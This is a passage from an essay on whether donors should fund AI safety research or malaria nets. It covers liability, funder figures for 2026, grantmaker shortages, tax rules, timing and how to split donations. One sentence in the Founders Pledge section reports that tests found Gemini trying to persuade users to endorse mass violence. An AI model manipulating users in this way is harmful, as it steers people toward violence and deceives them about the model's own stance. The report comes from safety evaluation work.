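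In the forum discussion *Leif Wenar's The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, GiveWell replied that its research already takes possible side effects into account, that most of Wenar's information was available on GiveWell's website, and that parts of his article were misleading. Others argued that Wenar's test would condemn almost any action, since nobody can trace every consequence. One commenter thought that most of the side effects GiveWell leaves out are fairly small and that many are good. But the commenter saw some merit in the complaint that GiveWell's short summaries, with a donation button underneath, sound more confident than its detailed research.

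The fishing example weakens GiveWell's estimate less than it seems to. GiveWell already subtracts the protection lost when households don't use their nets as intended, which includes using them to fish. Fishing with the nets also harms fish stocks, but that harm would have to be enormous to outweigh the lives saved. The study in the Congo also measured child deaths directly, and they fell. If nets had quickly killed large numbers of children in some unexpected way, those deaths would have been included in the same figures.

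Slower harms, such as a depleted fishery or a shop that closes because people get their nets free, could still escape notice, so Wenar is right that nets carry some unmeasured risk. But researchers know that the main effect of nets is good and are unsure about the side effects, whereas they are often unsure about even the main effect of AI safety research. This difference is large, but it is one of degree, and more evidence could narrow it.

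Despite this criticism of aid, Wenar supports donations to AI safety, at least from people who work in AI. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that he would be "very enthusiastic" if they spent their money improving their own industry, because they know it better than anyone. He also warned that the people they fund will struggle to resist commercial pressure unless the whole industry is accountable. His praise doesn't apply to most donors, who know no more about AI labs than about villages in the Congo.

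### Should AI companies pay?

Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever causes pollution should pay to prevent it or clean it up. Applied to AI, this means companies that earn money from a dangerous technology should pay to make it safe. A donor who pays instead subsidizes some of the world's most valuable companies.

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues for making AI companies pay for the harm they cause, as an alternative to harsh limits on research. *Why AI Safety Should Be For Profit* adds that companies spend on safety because they fear lawsuits, fines, nervous investors and the loss of talented staff, and rarely for ethical reasons. If so, a donor who wants safer AI might do better to support stricter laws than to pay for research.

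But the threat of lawsuits is a weak deterrent to the worst disasters, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Lawfare, a law and security publication, gives three reasons why AI companies spend too little on safety: they are racing one another, the technology changes faster than regulators can write rules, and they couldn't pay for a catastrophe. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate of the value of a life is $11.8 million, so a disaster that killed a million Americans would cost $11.8 trillion. That is 31 times what Anthropic was worth in February 2026, when investors valued it at $380 billion, according to Transformer. Anthropic would go bankrupt long before it had paid, so the last $11 trillion or so of damage gives it no financial reason to take more care.

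Lawfare's proposed remedy is to make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them causes but can't pay for. Each company would then have a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But the remedy still depends on companies judging the risk correctly, and Shulman and Thornley point out that the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to release a dangerous system.

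Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving answers the polluter-pays argument differently. He told Smith that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", and that governments won't move as fast as philanthropy. Several countries have set up government AI safety institutes, but Berger says the institutes have had trouble keeping staff. Meanwhile, donors can pay for experts and organisations that regulators will need, and regulators may later hire some of these people.

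Berger is right that companies shouldn't choose their own inspectors, but they could pay for the research without controlling it. A government could tax them and give the money to independent researchers. Giving a company's money to a charity doesn't by itself make the work independent. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that most directors of the OpenAI Foundation, which is supposed to hold OpenAI to its mission, also sit on the company's board. Berger's point about speed is stronger, because a tax that a government might introduce in five years won't pay for research today. He also has an interest in the answer, since Coefficient Giving funds the kind of organisations he was defending.

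A donation is no less useful because someone else ought to have paid but didn't. Governments ought to protect their citizens from malaria, but donors still buy nets. They ask how much of their money replaces what someone else would have spent, as GiveWell did for its grant in the Congo.

AI companies' incentive to pay for safety research varies by project. They have good commercial reasons to fund research that makes a model follow instructions, because customers want this. They have much less reason to fund a test that might delay a product, or research that supports stricter regulation. The polluter-pays argument is therefore a reason for donors to avoid the first kind of project and consider the others more seriously.

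Climate donors have faced the same problem for years. Fossil fuel companies could pay for the damage they cause, and donors who want them to can fund the campaign for a carbon tax. For vaccines, the obvious payer is the company that will sell the vaccine, rather than whoever caused the disease. But a company can't expect much profit from a vaccine against a virus that may never spread, which leaves that research to governments and donors.

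### Is it charity if it protects the donor?

People who fund AI safety research hope that it will save their own lives as well as everyone else's, while people who buy bed nets for the Congo almost never use the nets themselves. *Effective altruism is no longer the right name for the movement*, a forum post from 2022, argues that preventing extinction isn't altruistic in the ordinary sense. Its author, who organised an effective altruism group at Microsoft, worries about AI mainly because it might kill them and the people they love. The post suggests that a separate movement work on extinction risks and that effective altruism go back to helping people who are worse off.

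A donor may give to AI safety for selfish reasons, but the expected personal benefit is far smaller than the donation. Suppose $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, and a donor contributes $5,000. The donor's share of the reduction is one in 2 billion, which saves four lives in expectation across 8 billion people. If donors value their own lives at $10 million each, the personal benefit is worth half a cent. Including ten relatives and friends raises it to about five cents.

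One reader of the post made a similar calculation about careers. Someone who works on AI safety might have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction. That chance is worth thousands of lives to the world, but it benefits the person doing the work less than regular exercise would. The reader added that people think of climate campaigners as altruistic even though climate change threatens the campaigners too. The author agreed that self-interest is a poor reason for an individual to do this work, but still thought appealing to it was the best way to persuade the public and governments.

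Economists call this kind of protection a public good, because it benefits people whether or not they have paid for it. People and countries are both tempted to wait for someone else to pay, so public goods usually get too little money. Shulman and Thornley imagine a programme that cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by as much as their $400 billion package but costs $1 trillion. On their cautious estimate, the benefit to Americans is worth less than $1 trillion, so the United States wouldn't pay for the programme alone, but a group of countries that shared the cost would gain more than they spent.

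Gifts to AI safety research are no less charitable because the donors may benefit too. A donor in London gains nothing from a malaria vaccine but might one day need a vaccine against pandemic flu, and most people would call a gift to either kind of research charity. The benefit to donors helps explain why AI safety may lack money even though billions of people have an interest in it.

### Differences of kind and of degree

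| Cause | How a gift could do harm | Who else could pay | Does it protect the donor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | By speeding up AI | AI companies, governments | Yes |
| Pandemic preparedness | By causing a laboratory accident | Governments, some laboratories | Yes |
| Climate policy | By promoting a badly designed law | Fossil fuel companies, governments | Yes |
| Vaccine research | By causing a laboratory accident | Drug companies, governments | For some diseases |
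| Malaria nets | By encouraging overfishing | Governments | Almost never |

Contrary to the first premise, none of these features prevents a donor from comparing AI safety research with nets. The donor can lower the estimate to allow for possible harm, subtract whatever companies would have spent anyway, and count their own life as one among 8 billion. The resulting figure will be very uncertain, but GiveWell makes the same kinds of adjustments for nets, so the differences are ones of degree.

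Research on engineered pandemics combines all the features that might seem to make AI safety special. The work can cause the disaster it is meant to prevent, the laboratories that create the danger could pay for it, and everyone benefits, including the donor. The main difference is that pandemic measures also help against smaller outbreaks, which are common enough to study. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that costly happens about once a century, cutting the annual risk from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year to the country, even without any forecast of human extinction. AI safety has no comparable record of past disasters, though it may acquire one as AI systems cause more accidents.

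AI safety research differs in kind from nets only in who benefits. Donations for nets move money from rich people to some of the poorest people in the world, while AI safety research protects rich and poor alike, including the owners of AI companies. Someone who gives because global poverty is unjust has a reason to buy nets that holds however many lives AI safety research is expected to save. But this reason counts equally against most spending on pandemics that threaten rich countries. AI safety is one of several causes that protect everyone rather than specifically helping the poor, and effective giving has room for both kinds.

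AI safety and other effective giving may still end up with separate organisations. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) observes that AI safety groups are often displacing effective altruism groups at universities, and that some people want effective altruism to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. Separation might make each movement easier to explain to newcomers, but donors would still have to decide which one to fund.

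## Does AI safety research still need donors' money?

Donors who accept AI safety research as part of effective giving still have to ask what an additional donation would achieve. The cause used to appeal to effective givers partly because almost nobody funded it. Donors gave it about $9 million in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2026, one funder alone expects to commit more than $1 billion, and newly rich employees of AI companies may soon add much more. If funding is growing faster than the supply of good projects, further donations will achieve little, however serious the danger is.

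### How much money the field has

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving's staff have also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

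Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives figures for 13 funders as of 1 November. The table combines the five smallest.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate; includes biosecurity and cybersecurity |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target Longview has since taken off its website |
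| Macroscopic (Swiss non-profit) | 30 | 100 | Upper limit; includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation (pools money from over a dozen donors) | not listed | 100 | Its own plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Main grant round only |
| Lightcone Commons (new shared grant round) | 0 | 45 | Forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
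| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Mostly estimates |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

On these figures, the field's funding more than tripled in a year, and Coefficient Giving's share fell from 72% to 54%. Both shares are rough. Manifund counts some money twice, such as Coefficient Giving's grants to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants, though it doesn't expect this to change the overall picture. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain of the large figures, because by November the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants. Excluding that $250 million, Coefficient Giving's share is 62%. The totals also leave out most of what governments and AI companies spend on safety.

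Moskovitz also gives through funders other than Coefficient Giving. He is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, alongside the programmer Jaan Tallinn, and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. If all of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion comes from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna supply about 56% of the total, slightly more than the share from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder.

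### Can other donors do two to five times as much good?

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving told other donors that it could typically recommend grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. One reason it gave was that Good Ventures turns down some good opportunities, such as funding certain conservative groups that work on AI policy. It also admitted to blind spots, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had supported technical research while Coefficient Giving was slow to do so.

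Policy groups have a further reason to want other donors. A conservative group has more influence if its money comes from conservatives, and a group working on European policy benefits from European funders. Many of Coefficient Giving's main grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a charity won't take more than half its budget from Good Ventures and has reached that limit, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures.

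The match is worth less than it sounds, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar on something else. Suppose the charity does twice as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant. An outside dollar then produces 2 units of good and brings in a Good Ventures dollar that produces 2 more, but Good Ventures makes one dollar less of marginal grants, which loses 1 unit. The outside dollar has done 3 units of good. In general:

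good done by the outside dollar = 2 × (charity's cost-effectiveness ÷ that of Good Ventures' marginal grant) − 1

If the charity is no better than the marginal grant, the match adds nothing. For matching alone to make an outside gift 2 to 5 times as good, the charity has to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as the marginal grant.

Coefficient Giving published no calculation behind its range, which it gave while appealing for donors. Early in 2025, someone who had helped to choose the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants estimated that organisations Good Ventures wouldn't fund had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as others did. That estimate is lower than Coefficient Giving's range but gives it some support. Neither estimate compares AI safety with malaria nets. A gift could be five times as good as Good Ventures' marginal safety grant and still do less good than nets if that grant does very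 little.

### The shortage of grantmakers

Many people in AI safety think the field is shorter on grantmakers than on money. Grantmakers find projects, check the people and the plan, and recommend whether to fund them. In March 2026, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving guessed that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide did this work for AI safety. To grant $1.85 billion in a year, each would have to handle $31 million to $62 million. GiveWell has 79 researchers and expects to grant about $1 billion in 2026, or about $13 million per researcher.

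The best evidence that worthwhile research was going unfunded comes from Coefficient Giving's technical safety team. The team roughly tripled in size in a year, and its grants grew from $40 million to more than $140 million. Its staff thought the later grants did about as much good per dollar as the earlier ones. If the smaller team had already been funding everything worthwhile, the extra grants should have been noticeably worse. But the staff were judging their own grants, in a field where nobody can measure the final result.

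80,000 Hours quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, who expects a new AI grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient Giving hires one person fewer, Muehlhauser says, those millions usually sit in an account for another year. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which wrote the article to encourage people to become grantmakers.)

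Good projects may be scarce too. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants when Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, agreed that it had too few grantmakers. But when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. More grantmakers could also help with this, since they spend part of their time thinking up projects and recruiting people to run them.

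A sceptic asked on a forum why five well-known organisations, including METR and MATS, could each still use another $10 million if Coefficient Giving has money to spare. A manager at Coefficient Giving gave several possible reasons. Some organisations want a wider range of funders, and other funders' money is harder to find. Some could spend more money usefully, but not usefully enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar. Others have grown since their last grant or are waiting for someone to review them.

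So outside donors can be unusually useful even though the largest funder has more money than it can place. Giving directly to a policy group that needs independent funding eases a shortage of money, while giving the same amount to a fund whose staff can't spend what they already have only adds to the money waiting to be spent. Donors who ask Coefficient Giving for advice also take up its staff's time, which may be why it invites enquiries only from people giving at least $250,000 a year.

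### What the growth of 2026 changes

Coefficient Giving made its claim when other donors' money was much scarcer. According to Manifund's figures, funders other than Coefficient Giving gave $157 million in 2025 and will probably give about $852 million in 2026. For each dollar from Coefficient Giving, they supplied 38 cents in 2025 and will probably supply 85 cents in 2026. If every charity wanted half its money from elsewhere, other funders would need to supply a full dollar. The gap is now fairly small on average, but it is wider for a charity that wants to stay independent of AI companies, because the 85 cents falls to 60 without the OpenAI Foundation.

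Organisations that Good Ventures turns down also have more places to apply. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main round to distribute $14 million to $28 million, but recommended $63 million across 115 grants. Part-time evaluators from outside Coefficient Giving make the fund's recommendations, so some groups that Coefficient Giving rejects may now get Moskovitz's money through the fund.

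Small projects used to be another obvious opportunity for individual donors, because large funders had no time for them. But by November, BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,200, nearly all of them in 2026. Coefficient Giving also makes decisions faster than it used to. Only 12 days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Faster decisions keep some good projects from giving up while they wait, but they also make it less likely that a colleague will spot a bad one.

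Some funding gaps remain. A $1 million round hosted by Manifund attracted 581 applications, and its reviewers endorsed 91, but only 33 projects received money. At least 58 endorsed projects therefore got nothing from the round. At an average of about $30,000 each, funding those 58 would have cost less than $1.8 million, or about 0.1% of the field's expected funding for 2026. A small donor could do a lot of good by supporting projects like these, but a large funder could cover all of them with a single grant.

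Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants of $63,000 to $500,000. The smallest went to a coalition that had built a common format for reporting AI test results, which the US government's AI testing centre had already adopted. The grant paid for a public website where people could compare results. The largest went to FAR.AI, which had found in tests that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused to do so itself when asked directly. Google then built its own tests and cut this behaviour by more than 50 percentage points. The grant paid for further tests for the European Union's AI regulator, which needed them before it gained enforcement powers in August. Gifts like these can be well timed, but finding them takes expertise that most donors lack.

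Even if outside gifts still do 2 to 5 times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant, that marginal grant probably does less good than before. 80,000 Hours' formula assumes that each doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem. On that assumption, tripling the field's spending cuts the value of the next dollar by about two-thirds. A dollar given in 2026 that does three times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar would then do about as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar did in 2025. The danger may have become more urgent since 2025, which would offset some of the fall.

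Nobody has published a new estimate to replace the range of 2 to 5, and that range may no longer apply to the field as a whole. It is most plausible for individual charities that can name a large funder who won't pay and explain why.

### Research or lobbying?

Some supporters of AI safety argue that American donors should give to lobbying groups instead of research charities, even if they can afford to give less as a result. Companies can ignore safety research unless the law requires them to use it. By one count, the AI industry spent more than $100 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the largest AI safety lobbying group spent $310,000. Private foundations face legal limits on paying for lobbying, and large funders also worry about their reputations, so individual donors can fund it more freely.

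American tax law favours research. Donors can deduct gifts to charities registered under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, but these charities can do only a limited amount of lobbying and can't support candidates. Groups registered under section 501(c)(4) can lobby as much as they like, but gifts to them aren't deductible. Consider a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a research charity:

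- Since 2026, donors get no deduction for gifts up to 0.5% of their income, which is $25,000 here.
- The donor deducts the other $975,000 at the maximum rate of 35% and saves $341,250 in tax.
- The $1 million gift therefore costs the donor $658,750.

The donor could give $658,750 to a lobbying group for the same personal cost. Lobbying is the better choice if a dollar of it does at least 1.52 times as much good as a dollar of research. Someone with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 doesn't exceed the 0.5% threshold, so neither gift saves federal tax, and a dollar of lobbying only has to do as much good as a dollar of research. The example leaves out state taxes and gifts of shares. Many people at AI companies will want to give shares, which follow different rules.

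Readers corrected several points in the argument. Tax status is a poor guide to what a group does, because some 501(c)(3) charities, including MIRI, campaign for limits on AI, and several of them are also short of money. Coefficient Giving had also funded more policy work than the argument suggested. The argument's count of three policy grants in 2025 came from searching a list for the word "policy", and readers named at least five more large ones, though apparently all went to 501(c)(3) organisations. ControlAI, one of the recommended groups, accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more, so most donors can't give to it.

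Comparing $100 million with $310,000 is also unfair, because it sets a whole industry against one group, and the comparison is now out of date. *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October large amounts of safety money were going into election campaigns, so donors can no longer assume that political work is neglected.

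Grassroots campaigning may be an exception. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Vael Gates (2026) argues that groups organising ordinary people have received far less money than the rest of the field, whatever their tax status, and that they need funding within weeks. Gates used to work full time in grassroots advocacy, and the groups mostly wrote their own descriptions, which nobody has checked independently. Still, the case for a modest gift is more convincing for these groups than for a lobbying organisation that an AI company already backs.

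The tax penalty shouldn't decide the matter, because a factor of 1.5 is small compared with the uncertainty about what either kind of gift achieves. Lobbyists do much of their work in private, so it's hard for donors to tell who is good at it. A badly written law could also do harm. Donors have a good reason to fund lobbying if they think that safety techniques already exist and companies won't use them, but a better reason to fund research if they think nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe.

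### Give now or wait?

Much of the expected new money comes from Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 and whose founders and staff have pledged more than $100 billion to charity. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 for most of theirs, according to Canelakes, and they can withdraw their pledges. Some donors will put shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for paying out the money.

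80,000 Hours cites a forecast that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes. Only part of that would go to AI safety, but a 5% share would be $1.85 billion to $5 billion a year, enough to at least double the field's present funding.

If new money comes, a gift made now is worth more than one made later. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so those that grow now will be able to use the new money well. It also thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, which would leave less time for later gifts to help.

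If the field's spending rose from $1.85 billion to $5 billion a year by 2028, and the value of an additional dollar fell in proportion, a dollar that a donor saved until then would do 37% as much good as a dollar given now. Investing it at 5% a year would raise that to only 41%.

The new wealth could also disappear. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would personally have guessed higher. Chen suspects that existing donors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn also have much of their wealth tied to AI, so their giving might fall at the same time.

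If a crash cut the field's spending to $500 million a year, a dollar that a donor had saved would do 3.7 times as much good as a dollar given now. Ignoring investment returns, saving does more good on average than giving now only if the chance of such a crash is above about 19%. The real break-even point is probably higher, because a crash might also slow AI progress and make safety funding less urgent. A donor whose savings were in AI shares would lose much of the money when it was most needed.

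The field has lost promised funding before. In 2022 the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, promised large sums for AI safety and other causes, and some people left their jobs to start new projects. FTX collapsed within months, leaving more people competing for the remaining money. A charity that expands in 2027 in reliance on pledges could face a similar shortage, so a donor might do more good by promising it support for several years than by making one large gift.

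The case for giving now also depends on whether someone can spend the money now. Lightcone Commons expected to recommend its first grants around 23 October but had published no list of them by 1 November. The Transformative AI Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund's successor, had not published any grants either. Before giving to a fund, a donor should ask how much money it already holds and when it expects to spend it.

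### Global health after the aid cuts

Charities that prevent malaria and other diseases are also preparing for new money, but their existing funding gap is easier to see. The United States cut foreign aid sharply in 2025. That December, GiveWell judged that needs were greater than a year earlier and would keep growing. About $50 million of its grants in the first half of 2026 went directly to urgent gaps left by the cuts, including in HIV treatment, family planning and malaria prevention.

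*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (GiveWell, 2026) reports that needs far exceed what GiveWell expects to raise, even with Coefficient Giving's $1 billion. More than 4 million children under five die each year in low- and lower-middle-income countries. About seven in eight of these deaths would not happen if children there died at the same rate as children in rich countries. The problem is therefore far larger than the money available, though charities may not be able to prevent all of these deaths cheaply.

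More money has lowered the value of the next dollar in global health too. In 2026 GiveWell cut its funding threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6, which may allow it to make about $90 million in extra grants. A grant that only just qualifies now does a quarter less good per dollar than before. Coefficient Giving halved its own bar for global health. It nevertheless expects returns to fall more slowly for GiveWell's programmes than for its other global health grants, partly because it is easier to expand the delivery of nets or vaccines than research or advocacy (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026).

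The shortage of people that affects AI safety also affects global health. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) asks whether the field has enough detailed plans, and enough leaders to carry them out, to use billions of dollars in new donations well. GiveWell had to double its research staff in two years. But it can spend much of its money on extending programmes that already work to new places.

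An AI safety funder more often has to find someone with a new idea and judge whether that person can carry it out. A donor with $5,000 and little time can therefore be more confident that GiveWell will use the money well. To be as confident in an AI safety donation, the donor would need to find a charity that could spend $5,000 well and explain why no large funder had already provided the money.

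## How should an undecided donor divide money between the two?

Landsburg (1997), in *Giving your all*, argued that people who give small sums should pick the best charity and give it everything. A small gift leaves the problem almost exactly as large as it was, so the charity that was the best choice for the first dollar is still the best choice for the last. By this argument, a donor with $5,000 who is undecided between malaria nets and AI safety research should give it all to whichever seems better, rather than half to each.

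A gift of $5,000 raises AI safety's expected funding for 2026 by 0.0003%, which lowers the value of the next dollar by the same proportion under 80,000 Hours' formula. If safety research was even 1% better than nets before the gift, it is still better afterwards.

Landsburg imagines someone who plans to give $100 to the aid charity CARE today and $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow. If a stranger had already given CARE $100, the donor would still give to CARE today. So the donor's own $100 gift to CARE is no reason to switch to the Cancer Society tomorrow.

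Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* points out that if everyone gave only to the best charity, they would fill its room for more funding and then move on to the next, so it would not end up with all the money. It also argues that caring about several issues is no reason to split, since one of them will be the most pressing at any given time. That argument is harder to apply here because the donor can't tell which cause is more pressing, but doubt alone doesn't justify splitting. If the stakes are equal and nets have a 60% chance of being the better choice, the donor expects to do the most good by giving everything to nets.

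Some donors split their gifts because they want to be sure of doing at least some good. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that a dislike of risk, or of unknown probabilities, can be a good reason to do this. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, replies that people may avoid risk with their own welfare, but should maximise expected welfare when they choose for others. I find Snowden more convincing. If 10,000 donors each tossed a coin and gave everything to one cause, the two causes would receive about as much as if all 10,000 had split evenly. Splitting would therefore make little difference to the people helped, though it would protect each donor's confidence of having personally done some good.

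Snowden thinks the most persuasive reasons for splitting donations apply to large grantmakers rather than typical individuals. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, relied on such reasons.

### A budget for each outlook

Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) explains why Open Philanthropy didn't put all its money behind its best guess. A worldview here is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. One favours proven charities for the global poor, another helping farm animals, and a third preventing global catastrophes. People with different worldviews may disagree about facts, about values or about how to reason under uncertainty, and it is often hard to tell which.

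Open Philanthropy decided to give substantial money to every worldview it found highly plausible. It judged grants mainly by the standards of their own cause. An AI safety grant had to look strong compared with other safety grants and have a reasonable chance of competing with grants in other causes, but Open Philanthropy didn't require proof that it would do more good than buying bed nets.

Karnofsky begins with the case against dividing the money. At the time, GiveWell estimated that bed nets saved a year of life for about $100, and Open Philanthropy estimated that a dollar spent on campaigns against cages freed more than 200 hens. If each hen gained two years that were 25% better, a cent bought the equivalent of one year of hen life. The campaigns would then be 10,000 times as good as nets if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, and worthless if hens don't suffer in a way that matters.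 Very few positions in between make the two about equal. So one worldview is probably far better than the others, and a funder might do best to give all its money according to that one.

The case for diversification rests on diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that giving ten times as much to a cause like AI safety would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose a funder has ten equal sums of money and ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. Putting all the money behind the best one does 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while putting one sum behind each does 5 + 9 = 14.

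The same curve can apply to two causes. Suppose a foundation has $100 million, which would do 3 units of good if all of it went to AI safety research and 1 unit if all of it went to malaria prevention. If ten times the money does twice the good, doubling the money does about 23% more good.

| To AI safety | To malaria | Good from AI safety | Good from malaria | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
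| $80 million | $20 million | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| $50 million | $50 million | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| $0 | $100 million | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The foundation does more good by splitting, even if it doesn't mind risk. An 80–20 split is close to the best possible, but even an equal split does more good than giving everything to AI safety. The advantage disappears if one cause is much better than the other. If AI safety were 100 times as good as malaria prevention, giving everything to AI safety would do 100 units of good and an equal split would do 82.

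The donor with $5,000 is in a different position, because other people supply nearly all the money and the donor's gift is too small to noticeably reduce how much good the next dollar does. If a dollar for AI safety does three times as much good as a dollar for nets, an even split does a third less good than giving everything to AI safety. Karnofsky didn't think worldview diversification made sense for someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000, or for anyone highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest.

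Karnofsky also offers an argument from fairness. People with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich might agree that whoever gets the fortune will fund everyone's favourite cause up to the point of diminishing returns. On Karnofsky's curve, the rich person's own cause then does half as much good as it otherwise would, but everyone else's gains far more. Funding several causes also has practical benefits. A funder with staff in several fields can change its mind quickly. And if it backs ten long shots and none succeeds, it has some evidence that its judgement is poor, which it might never get from AI safety grants alone.

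### Who sets the shares?

Dickens (2016), in *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas?*, objects that even large foundations should concentrate on a few causes, because returns in the most promising ones are unlikely to fall fast enough to justify spreading money more widely. Later events give Dickens some support. In 2016 Karnofsky expected returns to diminish strongly once Open Philanthropy was giving a cause like AI safety more than tens of millions of dollars a year. The same funder now gives many times that, and its technical team has noticed little fall in the value of its grants. But the field has grown much larger since then, so Karnofsky may have been right about 2016.

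A more basic objection is that the shares are arbitrary. Karnofsky admitted in 2016 that Open Philanthropy had no detailed method for setting them. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018), he proposed dividing the money into "buckets", one for each worldview. Each bucket's size would depend on how likely the worldview was to be right, how much value was at stake if it was, and what a fair agreement between worldviews would require.

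Splitting money by probability and maximizing expected value can give very different answers. Suppose a donor thinks safety research has a 20% chance of being 1,000 times as good as bed nets and an 80% chance of achieving nothing. Splitting by probability gives safety research 20% of the money. Maximizing expected value gives it everything, because its expected value is 200 times that of nets. A donor who gives it 50% or 60% is compromising between the two rules, but can't point to a third rule that produces that number.

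Defenders of worldview diversification can reply that the expected values are arbitrary too. Whether safety research or nets saved more lives per dollar depended on a guess about how much risk the research removes. An arbitrary share at least limits how much good a donor loses through a bad guess. As long as neither gift does harm, a small donor who gives half to each cause does at least half as much good as the better choice would have done. A donor who gives everything to the worse cause may achieve almost nothing by comparison.

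How much this protection is worth depends on what the donor is undecided about. Some donors are unsure only about facts, such as how much a research grant lowers the risk. They can in principle measure both gifts in the same units, so by splitting they give up expected value for peace of mind. Others are torn between values, such as whether helping the worst-off matters more than helping the greatest number. They may have no common unit for comparing the two gifts, and so no way to apply the rule of giving everything to the best option. These donors can reasonably split even a $5,000 gift.

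### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Many people who distrust expected value worry about what philosophers call fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a donor with $2,000 choosing between two charities. One is certain to save a person from malaria. The other studies whether an exotic form of matter called positronium could be used to run happy minds forever in the distant future. The research will almost certainly fail, and the donation's chance of making the difference might be only 1 in 10^100. The research still has the higher expected value, because it could produce infinitely many happy lives.

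A theory is fanatical if it implies that, however much good a donor could do with certainty, a gamble with any probability of success above zero is better if its finite payoff is large enough.

Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson replies that people's instincts about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% risk of a catastrophic loss.

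Wilkinson also argues in small steps. A 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives is surely better than saving one life for certain. A slightly lower chance of saving vastly more lives seems better still, and the donor can keep making such trades until the chance of success is as small as you like. If every trade is an improvement, the final gamble must be better than saving one life for certain.

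Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, tell a similar story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then 100 years with a probability about 0.1% lower, and so on. After 50,000 trades the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10^21, and the person dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory must accept one of three unwelcome conclusions:

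- It can be reckless and approve of gambles like the final ticket.
- It can be timid and sometimes refuse a slightly smaller chance of a gain, however much larger the gain becomes.
- It can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

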